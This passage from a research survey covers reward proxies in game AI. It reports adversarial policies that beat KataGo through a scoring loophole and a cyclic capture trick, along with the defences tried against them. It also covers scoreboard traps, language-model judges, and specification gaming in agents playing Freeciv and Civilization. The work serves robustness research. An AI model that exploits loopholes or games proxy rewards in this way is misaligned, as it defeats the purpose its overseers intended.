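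Generals.io has only one kind of soldier, so it can't show how a reward affects the make-up of an army. In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026), Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues counted the units that agents built in MicroRTS, a small research game with workers and three kinds of soldier (Light, Heavy and Ranged). They trained two agents with the same game reward: 10 points for a win, −10 for a loss, 0.5 for each soldier ordered, and small amounts for harvesting, building and attacking. One agent also got extra reward for obeying commands such as "build Light units", while a separate program learned which commands led to wins.

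The agent with commands built an army of Light units against nearly every opponent. The agent without commands varied its army, and against three opponents it trained fewer than two soldiers per game. Against one of these three, the winner of a 2024 competition, it sent its workers to destroy the enemy's barracks and base within about 425 time steps, and it won all 100 games. It played the same way against a stronger program and lost 98 of 100 games.

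The worker attack is a degenerate strategy that depends on the opponent, but the bonus for soldiers can't explain it, because the attack earned almost none of that bonus. The agent with the monotonous army was also the better player. It won 97 of 100 games against the other agent, and 33 against the program that had beaten the worker attack 98 times. When Leenders and colleagues fixed its army for whole games, Light units were best or nearly best against every opponent except one, so on this map an army of one kind was mostly just good play. However, they trained each agent only once, and a second run might have produced different armies.

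The criterion for their "offense" command is also a small example of a proxy that looked fine during training. The agent met it in 79 percent of cases, just short of the 80 percent target. But when they gave the command in the middle of a game, the army advanced no further than it did under the command to defend. During training, the agent had mostly received the command in situations where the criterion was easy to meet anyway, so the success rate was weak evidence that it was obeying. They recommend measuring obedience by giving different commands in the same situation and comparing what the agent does.

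## Attack experiments: Go programs and the rules for counting territory

AlphaStar's exploiters searched for weaknesses in agents that were still learning. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues instead trained opponents against KataGo, a finished Go program. The first weakness they found depended on how a computer counts territory.

### How Go is scored

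In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. Players may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each player's score is the number of points they occupy or surround.

At the end of a game, some stones usually remain that the opponent could capture at any time. Go players call these stones dead. Capturing them all would be tedious, so the players agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. If they disagree, they play on or ask a referee.

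A program that scores thousands of games can't rely on players to agree which stones are dead. Many programs therefore use John Tromp and Bill Taylor's rules, which are set out on Tromp's page *The game of Go*. An empty point counts for Black only if paths through neighbouring empty points can reach Black stones but not White ones, and the same holds for White with the colours reversed. Removing dead stones by agreement is an optional amendment, and without it every stone on the board counts as alive.

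Here is an invented position on a five-by-five board, with B for Black and W for White:

```
    a  b  c  d  e
5   B  .  W  B  .
4   .  .  W  B  .
3   .  .  W  B  .
2   .  .  W  B  .
1   .  .  W  B  .
```

The Black stone in the corner is dead, because Black can't save it if White answers correctly. Two people would remove it and count 15 points for White and 10 for Black, before adding the bonus White usually gets for moving second. But if both players pass under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the nine empty points on the left border both colours and count for neither player, so Black wins by 11 to 5. White could have prevented this by capturing the corner stone before passing, which would not have reduced its score under area scoring.

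### The pass attack

KataGo learned Go through self-play (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). Its neural network suggests moves and predicts the result, while a search explores possible continuations. Search is measured in *visits* per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without search plays like a weak professional, and that it is superhuman above about 128 visits.

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes how a new program, the adversary, was trained to beat KataGo, whose network was kept fixed. The adversary started with a random network and learned only from its own moves. It had no access to the internals of KataGo's network, but it could query the network on any position to predict KataGo's replies. It first played an older, weaker version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it won more than half its games.

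The adversary learned to secure one corner and scatter stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo had far more territory. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, which ended the game. KataGo lost because the scattered stones kept that area from counting as its territory, as the corner stone does in the small example. Training the adversary took 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

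Playing without search, KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, its network predicted on average that it would win by 134.5 points, although it was one move away from losing by 86.

| KataGo's visits per move | Wins for the pass attack |
|---|---|
| No search | 99.9% |
| 8 | 88% |
| 16 | 8% |
| 32 or more | None |

For the games in which KataGo used search, these figures come from an adversary that simulated that search exactly. A version that needed less compute, because it predicted KataGo's moves as if KataGo did not search, won only 15 percent of games at 8 visits.

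### Was it a weakness at Go?

In the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, many Go players objected that KataGo had won these games under any rules people use, and that the attack exploited a scoring convention. One commenter thought KataGo deserved congratulations for playing the game people care about.

Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had lost under rules it was trained and configured to use. KataGo's network receives the rules as an input, and Wang and colleagues had switched off the options that make it pass more readily for human opponents. KataGo's version of the Tromp-Taylor rules removes some dead stones, but only inside territory that a player would keep even if they passed forever. KataGo's territory in these games did not meet that condition. Neither does White's in the small example, since Black could capture White's wall if White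 never answered.

The best evidence for their reply is that KataGo stopped passing when it was given more search. If it had been playing by human rules, more search should not have made it stop. One critic withdrew the objection for this reason. Another still argued that the network's first guess doesn't have to be right about such rare positions, because search is meant to correct it. That is a good defence of KataGo as a product, since people seldom run it with so little search. The network was still wrong about who was winning, but the pass attack is weak evidence of a flaw in how KataGo plays Go in normal use.

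Another experiment confirmed that passing was the cause. Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing while it still had a legal move outside its provably safe territory, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. But the patch created a new weakness, because sometimes neither player can safely move in part of the board and the right move is to pass. A different adversary learned to set up such standoffs against the patched program, although it lost to the unpatched one.

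### The cyclic attack

Next, Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against the patched KataGo. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, they had added the patch so that training would not get stuck on the passing trick. The new adversary was trained with about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo, and it found a way to win that does not depend on the rules for counting dead stones.

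The adversary first builds a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds this group with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it, which usually decides the game under any scoring rule. In one game that an expert analysed, until move 189 KataGo could have saved its ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. KataGo's network typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at more than 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

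| KataGo's visits per move | Wins for the cyclic attack | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

These games are against KataGo without the patch, so the wins can't be due to the patch. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a good home computer.

The adversary is otherwise a poor player. On an online Go server it ranked at about the level of a novice, and one of the researchers, an amateur, beat it. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the attack from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the server. He also beat the bot after giving it nine free stones at the start, an enormous advantage. The cyclic attack therefore shows that KataGo had a serious weakness at Go, which answers the objection to the pass attack.

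### Attempts to defend KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games, 0.08 percent at first, from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon lost nearly every game. After further training, however, the adversary won 47 percent of games against the new KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence again, and two new ones, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In the first new defence, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the second, the researchers trained a new Go program with a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's usual convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings.

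| Defence | Visits per move | Wins for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attackers in the table used rings. Another adversary used the gift attack and won 91 percent of its games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. KataGo gave away two stones and then could not capture one in return, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This attack worked less well against deeper search.

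The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a newly trained attacker won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little compute, but an attacker that could keep training beat each defence.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. It reduced what they call the attack probability from 70 to 24 percent on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues. This is only limited evidence of robustness, because they did not train a new attacker against the network.

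Evaluators can also avoid disputes about dead stones by changing what counts as a win. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of reward gaming by AI agents, includes Go positions that an agent must win against KataGo in at most eight moves. The agent wins only if KataGo resigns, so ending the game with two passes does not count.

### Trained attackers and ordinary players

The pass attack shows that an opponent trained to win against one fixed program can easily find a loophole in a scoring rule. Whether the attack is specification gaming depends on what the rules are for. If the rules are meant to represent Go as people play it, the adversary met the literal condition for winning while defeating its purpose. But Wang and colleagues wanted to find exploitable mistakes, so the adversary did what they had asked.

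These experiments don't measure how often a player that is trying to play well would end up using the same loophole. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. KataGo's self-play had not removed them either. This suggests that ordinary play rarely exposes them, at least against a program that searches.

Wang and colleagues found that when KataGo played without search, even simple scripted players that passed whenever passing would win could exploit the scoring loophole. An older version of KataGo lost every game to one that otherwise made random legal moves. The newest version lost almost half its games as Black to one that played around the edge of the board, though the scripted players usually won because of White's bonus points.

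### Winning by half a point

Training rewarded AlphaGo and many later Go programs only for winning, so a win by half a point earned the same reward as a win by fifty. Such a program chooses a move that wins by half a point 99 percent of the time over one that wins by thirty points 98 percent of the time. If both moves are certain to win, they earn the same reward, so the program may play one that needlessly gives up points, which Go players call a slack move.

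*SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) reports that such programs often win by small margins and play badly in handicap games, where one side starts with an advantage. *SAI* (2019) offers some evidence that slack moves don't come from a lack of skill. It describes a 9×9 match in which a later version of the program began to play slack moves once it was ahead. In later games, the program won despite handicaps of up to six points.

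Slack moves are good play if only winning matters. They are a problem for someone studying Go who uses the program to find the best move, because the reward does not distinguish that move from other winning moves.

Rewarding only the score creates the opposite problem. A player might have to choose between a certain half-point win and a gamble that wins by 40 points one time in five and otherwise loses by 5. The gamble averages 4 points, so a program that maximises its score takes it and usually loses. In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) trained a 9×9 program this way. In even positions, it repeatedly tried to increase its margin instead of settling for a narrow win, and lost as a result. It lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur and stayed weaker than a comparable program trained to win. However, they trained it only once, and some of its mistakes may have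 had other causes.

KataGo combines the two goals. If *x* is the final margin in points, its search maximises the average of

sign(*x*) + *c* · (2/π) · arctan((*x* − *x*₀)/*b*).

The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, *b* is the width of the board, *x*₀ is the margin the network predicts before the search, and *c* was 0.5 early in training and 0.4 later. The arctangent flattens out, so very large gains add little. With *c* at 0.4, the second term lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so any win is worth more than any loss.

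Suppose KataGo is predicted to win by 20 points on a full-size board and a safer move would give up 5 of them. Ignoring uncertainty about the margin, that move lowers the score term by about 0.066. Each percentage point added to the chance of winning raises the win-loss term by 0.02, so KataGo favors the safer move only if it raises that chance by more than about 3.3 percentage points. A program rewarded only for winning would favor it for any increase in that chance.

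Wu added the score term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for handicap play. The term discourages slack moves, but it did not prevent the pass attack. When a program already predicts a win by 134 points, capturing stones it has counted as dead does not improve its predicted result.

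## Measurement: how often the leader on the scoreboard ends up behind

A reward based on the running score assumes that players who are ahead now will usually finish ahead. Liu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, tested this assumption in eight games, including chess, Othello and Freeciv. They call a pair of positions a *scoreboard trap* if the one with the higher current score leads to the worse final outcome. Let *V*(*s*) be the visible score in position *s*, and *Y*(*s*) the average final outcome of games that continue from it. Positions *a* and *b* form a trap when

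*V*(*a*) > *V*(*b*) and *Y*(*a*) < *Y*(*b*).

This is the same condition that makes a proxy hackable, applied to positions instead of policies. In the earlier game, a farm costs 50 gold and yields 5 gold a turn. With 100 turns left, a player who has just bought a farm trails an otherwise identical player by 50 gold but will finish 450 ahead, so their two positions form a trap.

In *Deceptive Games* (2018), Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues designed small arcade games to mislead game-playing programs. In one game, the player gets 2 points for killing a hostage and 1 point for rescuing one. Only a player who rescues all three hostages can defeat the guards, who are worth 14 points each. A player who kills all three therefore leads a player who rescues them by 6 points to 3, but then loses the game. Every program the researchers tested was misled by several kinds of deception. These results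 show that such traps can mislead programs, but not how common the traps are in games not designed to contain them.

### Saving a position and playing it out

The result of one game is a poor measure of a position in the middle of it, because the result also depends on luck and later mistakes. Liu and colleagues therefore saved positions and had a program play each one to the end many times with different random seeds. *Y* is the average result. In Freeciv, the game's built-in bots finished each saved game eight times.

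They then paired positions from different games that were at a similar stage, at most ten turns apart in Freeciv. They kept a pair only if the two average outcomes differed by more than twice their pooled standard error. Suppose position A has a score of 30 and position B has 24, but eight replays from each average 61 points for A and 75 for B. If single replays have a standard deviation of 12, each average has a standard error of 12/√8, or about 4.2, and the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 6. The gap of 14 is more than twice that, so they would keep the pair and count it as a trap, because A has the higher score but the worse average outcome. If the gap were 10, it would be too small and they would drop the pair.

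The trap rate is the share of traps among the pairs that remain after excluding those with tied visible scores. An uninformative score would have a trap rate of about 50 percent.

| Game | Visible score | Who played | Replays per position | Trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | Lead in the race | Weak search, 10% random moves | 100 | 8.1% |
| Catan | Public victory points | Bots that maximise points greedily | 48 | 14.4% |
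| Chess | Value of the pieces | Stockfish with added randomness | 20 | 16.0% |
| Hearts | Penalty points so far | Random play | 100 | 17.7% |
| Freeciv | The game's own score | Built-in bots | 8 | 26% |
| 2048 | Running score | One-move lookahead, 10% random moves | 100 | 31.2% |
| Go (9×9) | Area on the board | Weak search, 10% random moves | 100 | 38.8% |
| Othello | Lead in discs | Two-move search with randomness | 24 | 68.2% |

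The exact order of the games means little. More replays can decide closer pairs, and the score probably misleads more often in those. Several of the programs were also deliberately weak, and the outcome of a position depends on who plays it out. A strong backgammon player might win from a good position that the weak program would lose. In Catan, part of the rate comes from hidden information, because the visible score leaves out the victory-point cards that players hold in secret, while the final result includes them.

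### Why the player with more discs loses at Othello

Othello is the only one of the eight games in which the leader is more likely to lose than to win. Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must enclose at least one line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the enclosed discs change colour. Whoever has more discs at the end wins, so beginners often flip as many as they can on every move.

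Rose (2005), the 2001 world champion, explains in *Othello* why this fails. A player has to flip something to move, so if White owns most of the discs around the outside of the occupied area, White has few legal moves and Black has many. Eventually White has to play next to a corner, which lets Black take the corner. Nobody can flip a disc in a corner, and it also protects the discs beside it. In one of the book's examples, White makes the move that flips the most discs, nine. White had nine legal moves before that and has only two after Black's reply, both of which give up a corner.

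Rose also gave White free extra turns in a position that an Othello program had rated as a win for White by about 2 discs. With one extra turn, the estimate changed to a loss for White by about 9 discs. After several more, it was a loss by about 35, even though Black had only one disc left on the board.

Othello discs also keep changing colour until the end of the game. In the last tenth, 33 percent of Othello pairs are still traps, compared with 2 percent in chess, where captures are permanent.

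### Early leads in Freeciv

Freeciv's score mostly counts what a nation has already built. In version 2.6, the game's code awards 1 point for each citizen, 2 for each technology and 5 for each wonder, a special building that only one nation can own (The Freeciv Project, 2003). Culture, military units and a successful spaceship can add more. Liu and colleagues used the newer version 3.2.5, in which the weights may differ. Under the rules of their main experiments, a city loses two citizens when it builds a unit of settlers. A player who expands therefore loses points at first and recovers them only when the new city has grown.

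As one would expect from the payback rule, traps are most common early on.

| Part of the game | Freeciv | Chess | Go (9×9) | Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tenth | 55% | 6% | 0% | 61% |
| Third tenth | 40% | 21% | 21% | 72% |
| Fifth tenth | 29% | 12% | 58% | 69% |
| Seventh tenth | 24% | 5% | 37% | 59% |
| Last tenth | 8% | 2% | 15% | 33% |

In the first tenth of a Freeciv game, the score is slightly worse than a coin toss at predicting who will do better. The leader ends up behind less often later on, partly because the current score becomes the final score as the game runs out. The overall rate of 26 percent is an average over turns 10 to 115 of a 120-turn game, so a sample with more early positions would have a higher rate. Freeciv's older "classic" rules gave almost the same figure, 27 percent. Go instead has the most traps in the middle of the game. One likely reason is that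 a simple area count treats dead stones as alive, the same weakness that the pass attack exploited.

Longer games also seem to make the score less reliable. Liu and colleagues compared Freeciv games of 60, 70 and 80 turns. The correlation between current and final scores fell from 0.81 to 0.53 to 0.12, while the trap rate went from 30 to 31 to 54 percent. This is weak evidence for a general rule, since they played only ten games of each length, and the 120-turn games in the main measurement had a lower trap rate than any of these. The replays were also less informative in the 80-turn games, where their averages correlated with actual final scores at only 0.58, compared with 0.98 in the 60-turn games.

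Pairs from different games compare different maps, and a nation on a small island may lead early and finish behind because it runs out of land, whatever its player does. To check this, Liu and colleagues compared games that their agents had played from the same saved start, on the same turn. The leader finished at least six points behind in 18 to 23 percent of the decided pairs up to turn 69, and in 7 to 10 percent after that. Traps therefore don't depend on unequal maps. However, each game was played out only once, so some of the reversals were probably due to bad luck later in the game rather than a worse position.

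### Language models as judges

A well-informed observer might still recognise the better position when the score is misleading. Liu and colleagues gave language models text descriptions of two Freeciv positions and asked which would reach the higher final score. Each description listed every player's score and the gold, technologies, cities and units of the player being judged. The test had 300 trap pairs and 300 other pairs, and the models saw each pair in both orders.

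| Judge | Correct on other pairs | Correct on traps | Correct on traps after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 79% | 26% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 26% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 29% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 80% | 33% | 38% |
| GPT-6-astra | 82% | 34% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 77% | 26% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on replays | 88% | 77.5% | Not tested |

The warning was a sentence in the prompt explaining that the visible score can mislead and that the future outcome decides. It barely helped.

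An accuracy below 50 percent on the trap pairs is less bad than it sounds, because the higher score is the wrong choice in every one of them. Any judge that gives the score some weight will do badly on these pairs, and one that always follows it will get none right. Accuracy across both kinds of pair is a fairer measure. In a mixture with 26 percent traps, always choosing the higher score would be right 74 percent of the time. At the accuracies in the table, GPT-6-astra would be right about 69 percent of the time and the trained model about 85 percent. This calculation is rough, because the test pairs came from different games than the 26 percent figure, but it suggests that all five of the large models would have done better by always choosing the higher score.

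Models do not make this mistake in every game. In a similar test on Othello, GPT-5.6-sol ranked 81 percent of traps correctly but only 49 percent of the other pairs. It seems to have applied too widely the rule that having many discs can be a bad sign. Books and websites contain much more advice about Othello than about the final scores of 120-turn Freeciv games, which may explain the difference between the games.

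The successful judge started as Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that did no better than the large ones before training. Liu and colleagues trained it on 10,800 pairs labelled with the position that had actually led to the higher final score. It then ranked 2.3 times as many traps correctly as GPT-6-astra, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 1.8 to 3.0. (They report this as "1.26 times more accurate", meaning 126 percent more.)

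The labels made much of the difference. In a smaller experiment, two copies of the model learned from the same 3,592 pairs, one with labels from replay outcomes and the other with labels from GPT-5.6-sol's opinions. The first ranked 61 percent of traps correctly and the second 39 percent, not far above GPT-5.6-sol itself. A model that learns from another model's judgement tends to pick up its mistakes.

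The judge also used more than the score. It ranked 69 percent of traps correctly when the researchers hid all the score numbers, but only 11 percent when it had nothing but those numbers. Under Freeciv's classic rules, which were not part of its training, its accuracy on traps fell to 59 percent. That is far better than the untrained model's 24 percent, but its lead over GPT-6-astra, which reached 49 percent, could be due to chance.

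### Training agents on three rewards

Liu and colleagues then trained agents to play Freeciv, using Qwen3-8B, another small language model. Each agent ran one nation against three built-in bots. The researchers rewarded one group only with the final score, another with the scoreboard score during play, and a third with the judge's forecasts.

To turn the judge's comparisons into a number, they had it compare the current position with four reference positions whose final scores they knew. Suppose those scores are 10, 20, 30 and 40. If the judge gives the current position an average chance of 50 percent of beating them, the forecast is the middle of the list, 25. If the chance rises to 60 percent after a move, the forecast becomes 28, so the agent gains 3 points of potential-based reward. With Φ(*s*) for the forecast and *R* for the actual final score, the training signal for the decision at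 step *t* is

Σ λ^(*k*−*t*) · [Φ(*s*ₖ₊₁) − Φ(*s*ₖ)] + λ^(*T*−*t*) · [*R* − Φ(*s*_T)],

where the sum runs from *k* = *t* to the last step before the end, *T*. If λ were 1, all the intermediate forecasts would cancel and leave *R* − Φ(*s*ₜ), the final score minus the current forecast. They set λ to 0.9, so the correction at the end counts for only about 1.5 percent of its value to a decision 40 steps earlier. Early decisions therefore depend almost entirely on the judge, which makes the judge a proxy that an agent could learn to game. As a safeguard, the researchers regularly proposed new reference positions from recent games, and adopted them only if the resulting forecasts still correlated with final scores. The threshold was a rank correlation of 0.2, which is quite low.

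The agents first trained on the last 20 turns of the game, then the last 40, the last 80 and finally all 120. Each phase continued training the agent from the previous phase. The table gives the average gain in final score over each phase, measured on 45 starting positions not used in training.

| Turns left | End-of-game reward | Scoreboard | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.53 | 2.72 | 0.62 |
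| 40 | 7.11 | 3.68 | 3.61 |
| 80 | 5.04 | 0.83 | 8.94 |
| 120 | 2.87 | 4.87 | 2.77 |

In all three training runs, the judge helped most in the phase that starts at turn 40, with 80 turns left, when traps are still common. That fits the idea that the scoreboard is a poor training signal when the leader often ends up behind.

Some of this gain was catching up. In one run, the agent learned nothing useful from the judge in the phase with 40 turns left, when its score fell by 0.4 points. The same run gained the most of any in the phase with 80 turns left, 11.6 points, but finished that phase at 52.4, the lowest score of the nine agents. It must have started the phase at about 40.8, close to the untrained model's 40.7. In the other two runs, the judge led the end-of-game reward by 0.7 and 6.9 points, so catching up may not explain everything.

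The final scores over full games give a different picture.

| Reward | Final score | Games in which the nation was destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 7.38 | 30.0% |
| End of game | 23.21 | 4.2% |
| Scoreboard | 23.29 | 3.5% |
| Judge | 21.30 | 9.7% |
| Scoreboard, then judge | 22.37 | 6.0% |
| End of game, then judge | 23.35 | 4.0% |

The agent trained on the scoreboard did as well as the best agent, while the one trained on the judge alone scored two points lower. Roughly three quarters of that gap comes from destroyed nations, which count as zero. Among surviving nations, the average is about 23.6 for the judge-trained agent and 24.1 for the scoreboard-trained agent.

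In the mixtures, the reward shifted gradually to the judge around turn 35. In all three runs, both mixtures gained more in the last phase than the judge alone, by an average of 2.4 points. This comparison is fair because the agents all started the phase from the same place. The order also mattered, since starting with the judge and switching to the end-of-game reward gained only 1.76 points, compared with 5.15 for the reverse. But the best mixture's final lead over the plain scoreboard, 0.06 points, is too small to be meaningful.

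A reward that misleads so often can still work because training uses all the comparisons, not just the traps. In the agents' own full games, the scoreboard ranked positions better than the judge at every stage. Its rank correlation with the final score was about 0.35 on turns 10 to 29, against 0.1 for the judge, and 0.78 on turns 50 to 69, against 0.54 to 0.60. The judge did much better in the test on pairs, but half of those pairs were traps, on which the scoreboard is wrong by definition, and the test left out close calls. Comparing each position with only four others may also have made the judge's forecasts too coarse to guide training.

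### From positions to players

A scoreboard trap is a fact about two positions, and it shows only that following the score could mislead a player. It doesn't show that any player has been misled, let alone exploited the score at the expense of the goal. Finding out whether players fall for traps requires looking at their moves. The scoreboard-trained agent's strong result is some evidence that the traps did little lasting harm in this setting.

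In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) studied three small games, including Othello on a 6×6 board. For each game they defined a greedy move, which in Othello is the one that flips the most discs. They then selected situations where a search rated the greedy move much worse than the best move, and counted how often the player chose a move better than the greedy one.

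People improved within their first few games. Of the eleven who played Othello, ten got better at decisions where one move was clearly best, and seven got better at keeping their own options open while limiting the opponent's. Guo and colleagues also tested four kinds of language-model agent that learn from notes on earlier games. These agents improved only in short, irregular stretches. They often wrote down sound advice, such as preserving mobility, but then did not follow it. They were not rewarded for discs, so this was probably weak play rather than specification gaming, which suggests that a player can fall into a trap even when no reward encourages it.

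### The final score is a proxy too

The Freeciv replays compare the current score with a later one, but a high final score is not the usual way to win. According to the Freeciv Wiki's *Freeciv Manual*, a player wins by destroying every other civilisation or by being the first to reach Alpha Centauri with a spacecraft. The highest score wins only if neither has happened by the end of the game. Liu and colleagues stopped after 120 turns and measured the agent's own score, not its lead. On that measure, 40 points against a rival's 60 is a better result than 30 against 25, although only the second would win.

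Freeciv's developers removed a scoring bonus for happy citizens because players could manipulate it too easily on the last turn, according to a comment in the Freeciv Project's code. Players presumably did this by spending on luxuries when they no longer needed to save money for later turns. A replay that ended on that turn would have recorded the inflated score as a better outcome, and a judge trained on such replays would have learned to favour positions that made the manipulation possible.

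## Observation: language models playing full games of Civilization

Liu and colleagues' Freeciv agents learned from a reward, but most language-model agents that play Civilization games get no training from the game. They read a description of the position and some instructions, and the model does not change during play. If such an agent buys too many soldiers and no libraries, it could be gaming a score named in its instructions or just planning badly, but it did not learn this from a faulty reward in the game.

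As with other players, the test is whether neglecting the investment lowered the agent's score under its own objective. If it did, the failure is one of competence. This test requires comparable games in which a player did make the investment.

### Six demands on one pool of resources

*CivRealm* (Qi, Chen et al., 2024) introduced software that lets AI agents play full games of Freeciv. Its language-model agents ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. One of them, Mastaba, had an "advisor" with an overview of the whole nation and expanded much faster than a version without one. But Freeciv sends pirates once a player's score passes a threshold, so Mastaba faced an invasion earlier and could not fend it off.

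*SAGA* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses CivRealm to study how agents divide their resources among technology, government, diplomacy, city development, expansion and the military. All six draw on what the cities produce, so a city building a catapult can't build a granary at the same time. Jin and colleagues argue that existing agents overreact to urgent events, such as an approaching army, and neglect investments whose benefits come slowly. They attribute this partly to agents reading the entire game state at every step and writing a single plan for everything, so that an emergency can displace other priorities.

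The new planner, also called SAGA, starts each turn from a short summary and looks up details only as needed. It writes separate plans for different areas, so an emergency can change the military plan without cancelling a granary. Every six turns it sets short-term goals, such as producing three settlers and two granaries within ten turns. It also receives text descriptions of what is near each unit and city.

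Jin and colleagues compared SAGA with five other planners, most of which they adapted from other games. All six used the same language model, Doubao-Seed-1.8, and each played ten games of up to 150 turns on the same map. The table gives each planner's averages at the end of its games. Military strength is the total attack strength of the surviving units.

| Planner | Score | Technologies | Cities | Buildings | Military strength |
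|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA | 60.7 | 13.4 | 8.9 | 16.3 | 59.3 |
| CoS | 47.8 | 13.3 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 24.4 |
| HIMA | 43.7 | 10.8 | 7.5 | 3.2 | 28.9 |
| Optimus-2 | 41.5 | 12.6 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 35.9 |
| Mastaba | 39.0 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| EpicStar | 35.4 | 10.2 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 23.1 |

SAGA's lead in buildings is statistically significant against all five planners. Its lead in score is significant against only three of them, and could be due to chance against CoS and HIMA.

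According to Jin and colleagues, the score adds up citizens, technologies and wonders, so ordinary buildings earn nothing directly. An agent that exploited this formula might skip granaries, but SAGA, the planner with the most buildings, also had the highest score. SAGA and CoS knew almost the same number of technologies, so SAGA's lead of 12.9 points must come mostly from citizens and wonders, and granaries help cities grow. The planners that neglected their cities therefore probably lost points. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of buildings, because SAGA differs from the other planners in several ways, including the expert-written strategic advice in its prompts.

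Running SAGA without its short-term goals gives a better comparison. Its cities and army stayed about the same, but it ended with 5.9 technologies instead of 13.4 and 5.9 buildings instead of 16.3. Its score fell from 60.7 to 45.1. Each technology is worth 2 points in the code of Freeciv 2.6, and at that rate the missing technologies account for about 15 of the 15.6 points lost. Abandoning research was therefore a mistake even for an agent whose only objective was the score.

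The evidence that the other planners bought too many soldiers is weaker, because SAGA ended with the strongest army. The table leaves out units that died, so the other planners may have put more into soldiers and lost them. The share of production that went to soldiers would be a better measure.

Jin and colleagues also describe SAGA's two lowest-scoring games on this map. In one, the main cities kept producing redundant units instead of marketplaces and wonders, while the frontier cities never got walls and fell late in the game. In the other, the empire went on the defensive against barbarians and kept science spending at 20 percent, which stalled its research. Both games also involved neglect, but they were chosen for their low scores, so they can't show whether some high-scoring games were just as lopsided.

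An agent sometimes repeats a mistake it has already identified. SAGA, running on the weaker GPT-4o-mini, played five games on a poor map and received a written review of earlier games before each new one. It scored 61 in the third game, with 14 technologies, but only 35 in the fifth, with 5 technologies and too much military spending. The reviews had correctly identified the problem and recommended a correction, but the planner did not reliably carry it out.

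### Missed warnings and unfinished plans

*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap between plans and actions in Civilization VI. Its agents play through 76 software tools and see only the information they request. A human player notices the map and the scores without trying, but an agent that never checks its rivals' progress may not know that one of them is about to win. All agents received the same playbook, which advised them to check progress towards every type of victory every 20 turns.

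The agents checked only every 30 to 75 turns. They lost 20 of their 23 games, and in every loss a check would have revealed the threat at least 20 turns before the end. In eight of those losses, the agent did not check at all during the last 20 turns.

| Model | Games | Wins | Defeats without a late check | Near-term plans carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 3 of 6 | 48.2% |
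| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 0 | 4 of 8 | 63.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 1 | Not measured |

Infrequent checking alone would produce roughly eight such defeats out of 20. If an agent checks every 33 turns, a randomly placed 20-turn window has a 39 percent chance of containing no check. The agents therefore need not have become less attentive towards the end. In the other 12 defeats they checked and still lost, and Andrews and colleagues do not claim that more checks would have won games.

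The last column comes from diaries in which the agents wrote concrete plans for the next five to ten turns, such as founding a second city. Andrews and colleagues examined 142 of these commitments, giving full credit for those carried out within ten turns and half credit for those partly carried out. Allowing 20 turns raised the overall score only from 57.7 to 63.4 percent. A language model did the grading and agreed with a human on 92 of 100 commitments. The measure can't distinguish forgetting a plan from sensibly dropping it, for instance because an enemy has arrived at the planned city site.

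None of this looks like specification gaming. Neither the score nor the victory conditions reward an agent for ignoring its rivals, and checking on them uses up no turns. The agents did not generally neglect expansion either. By turn 100, the three models with several games averaged 4 to 4.7 cities, in line with the playbook's target of four or five. The agents also sometimes sustained a long plan, since all three wins came through science, which takes long investment in research and then in space projects.

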